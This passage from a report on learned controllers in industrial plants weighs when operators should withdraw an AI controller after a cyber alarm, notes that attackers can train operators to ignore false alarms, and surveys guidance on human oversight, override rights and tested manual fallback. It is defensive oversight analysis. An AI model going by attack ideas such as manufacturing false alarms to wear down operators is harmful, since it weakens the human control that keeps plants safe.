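(0.0001 × 0.9) / (0.0001 × 0.9 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.9%

That probability is slightly too low to justify withdrawing the controller, even for the practised crew. An operator could then compare the column's thermometer with a local gauge. If the two disagree in 80% of attacks and 5% of other cases, a disagreement raises the probability of an attack to about 13%, and either crew should withdraw the controller.

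In a national crisis, when attacks might begin on one day in 100, the first alarm would mean a 48% probability of an attack, and the crew should fall back to manual or conventional control immediately. As the threat rises, the crew should therefore need less evidence to fall back. CI Fortify's graduated isolation plan already takes this approach to network connections.

These numbers are illustrative, and an attacker can change them, for example by triggering a false alarm every day for a month so that operators learn to ignore it before the real attack. The second check should therefore use equipment the attacker cannot reach, such as a mechanical gauge. It also has to be quick, because in the earlier example a column that started on target could become unrecoverable after nine minutes of the worst possible commands. It may be worth waiting two minutes for a gauge reading, but operators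 should not wait half an hour for a security analyst to call back.

Operators also have options between withdrawing the learned controller entirely and doing nothing. They can narrow the range in which it may move the valve, or let it make recommendations while a PI loop controls the column. Either option would reduce both the damage from a real attack and the disruption from a false alarm.

When an attacker blocks the link, operators have less choice because the commands have already stopped. The best defence is to design the plant so that it can switch to conventional control with little disruption, and to keep it there until the link has been stable for some time, so that the attacker can't force it to switch back and forth.

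### How much learned control to allow

#### AI only with a tested alternative

Lee advises companies to document their AI dependencies, ask vendors for continuity commitments and keep the ability to operate without AI. He sells industrial security monitoring, which he also recommends, but a fallback would not require his products. *Proving human fallback before AI runs the system*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that plants and hospitals should deliberately test human fallback before they depend on AI. The Payne Institute's *Managing the AI Future* proposes that public contracts name who can override the AI and describe how to operate when data or connections are lost. It acknowledges that procurement requirements can become too heavy.

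Pendleton and colleagues argue that such measures should come soon, before it becomes too expensive to reverse course. They compare AI with the internet, which has exposed utilities to cyber threats since they began connecting to it in the 1990s. They expect AI to replace workers gradually, which would leave fewer opportunities for people to step in. Price (2026), in *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers*, similarly argues that employers who assume permanent automation is imminent could destroy the training and career paths that produce essential workers. If the column's fallback needs five experienced operators, it is of little use at a plant that stopped training new ones ten years ago.

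#### Limits on active control

The agencies behind the 2025 guidance advise operators to limit active control by AI without a "human in the loop", a person who takes part in its decisions. They also write that large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) propose four levels of human oversight for AI in critical infrastructure, depending on the task's complexity, the risk and the severity of the possible consequences. Their reason is that AI can handle the kinds of uncertainty found in its training data but struggles with cascading failures that go beyond them.

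Human approval protects against bad commands, but it can bring back much of the work that automation removed, as Google's operators found when their controller only made recommendations. Bainbridge's account of monitoring also suggests that a person who approves a setpoint every five minutes may stop checking it properly. Approval makes more sense for rare, large changes, such as starting a chiller or raising the column's feed by a fifth, than for every small valve movement.

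#### The case for accepting the dependency

Companies that use learned controllers emphasise what they gain, such as the steam and labour saved at ENEOS. McKinsey's *Stable, secure, and scalable* argues more broadly for autonomous IT systems, in which software would fix common failures and people would step in only for truly new ones. Industrial plants are less able to rely on this approach, because people would have had the least practice at the rare interventions left to them.

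Some security experts also want more AI in control networks to defend them. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published by the OT Cyber Coalition on 17 November 2026, draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants and makes 18 recommendations to the US government. They include support for AI-enabled cyber defences in operational technology and measures to keep services running during disruptions. These aims can conflict if the defensive AI runs in a cloud, because a plant that isolates its network loses the AI just when operators need to know whether an intruder is still inside.

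A rough calculation shows that learned control can be worth having even if the plant depends on it. Suppose the learned controller on a column saves steam worth 4% of the plant's sales, and the plant has to isolate for 90 days once in ten years, or about 2.5% of the time. If the fallback works, the plant keeps 97.5% of the saving. If there is no fallback and production stops, the plant loses about 2.5% of its sales over the decade, which is still less than it saved.

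But the fallback is also worth having. If the controller cuts steam use from 100 to 60 units and the saved 40 are worth 4% of sales, the remaining 60 cost 6%. The quarterly manual shifts described earlier would raise steam use by 1.2%, or about 0.07% of sales. They could prevent a stoppage that costs a quarter of a year's sales, so counting only the steam, the practice would pay for itself if it prevented one such stoppage every 340 years. Training, maintenance and spare capacity would add to the cost, but the total could be much higher and the practice would still be worthwhile.

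The calculation includes only the company's own losses. A rubber manufacturer bears most of the cost of its own stoppage, but if a water company stopped supplying water, its customers would bear most of the harm. The water company might therefore spend too little on fallback even if it had judged its own risks correctly. This is the best argument for making some of the guidance compulsory. According to Greig (2026), in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*, the OT Cyber Coalition has asked CISA for a binding directive on OT security at federal agencies, which use more than 8,000 buildings. Such a directive would not cover privately owned plants or town water works, which could still choose whether to test a fallback.
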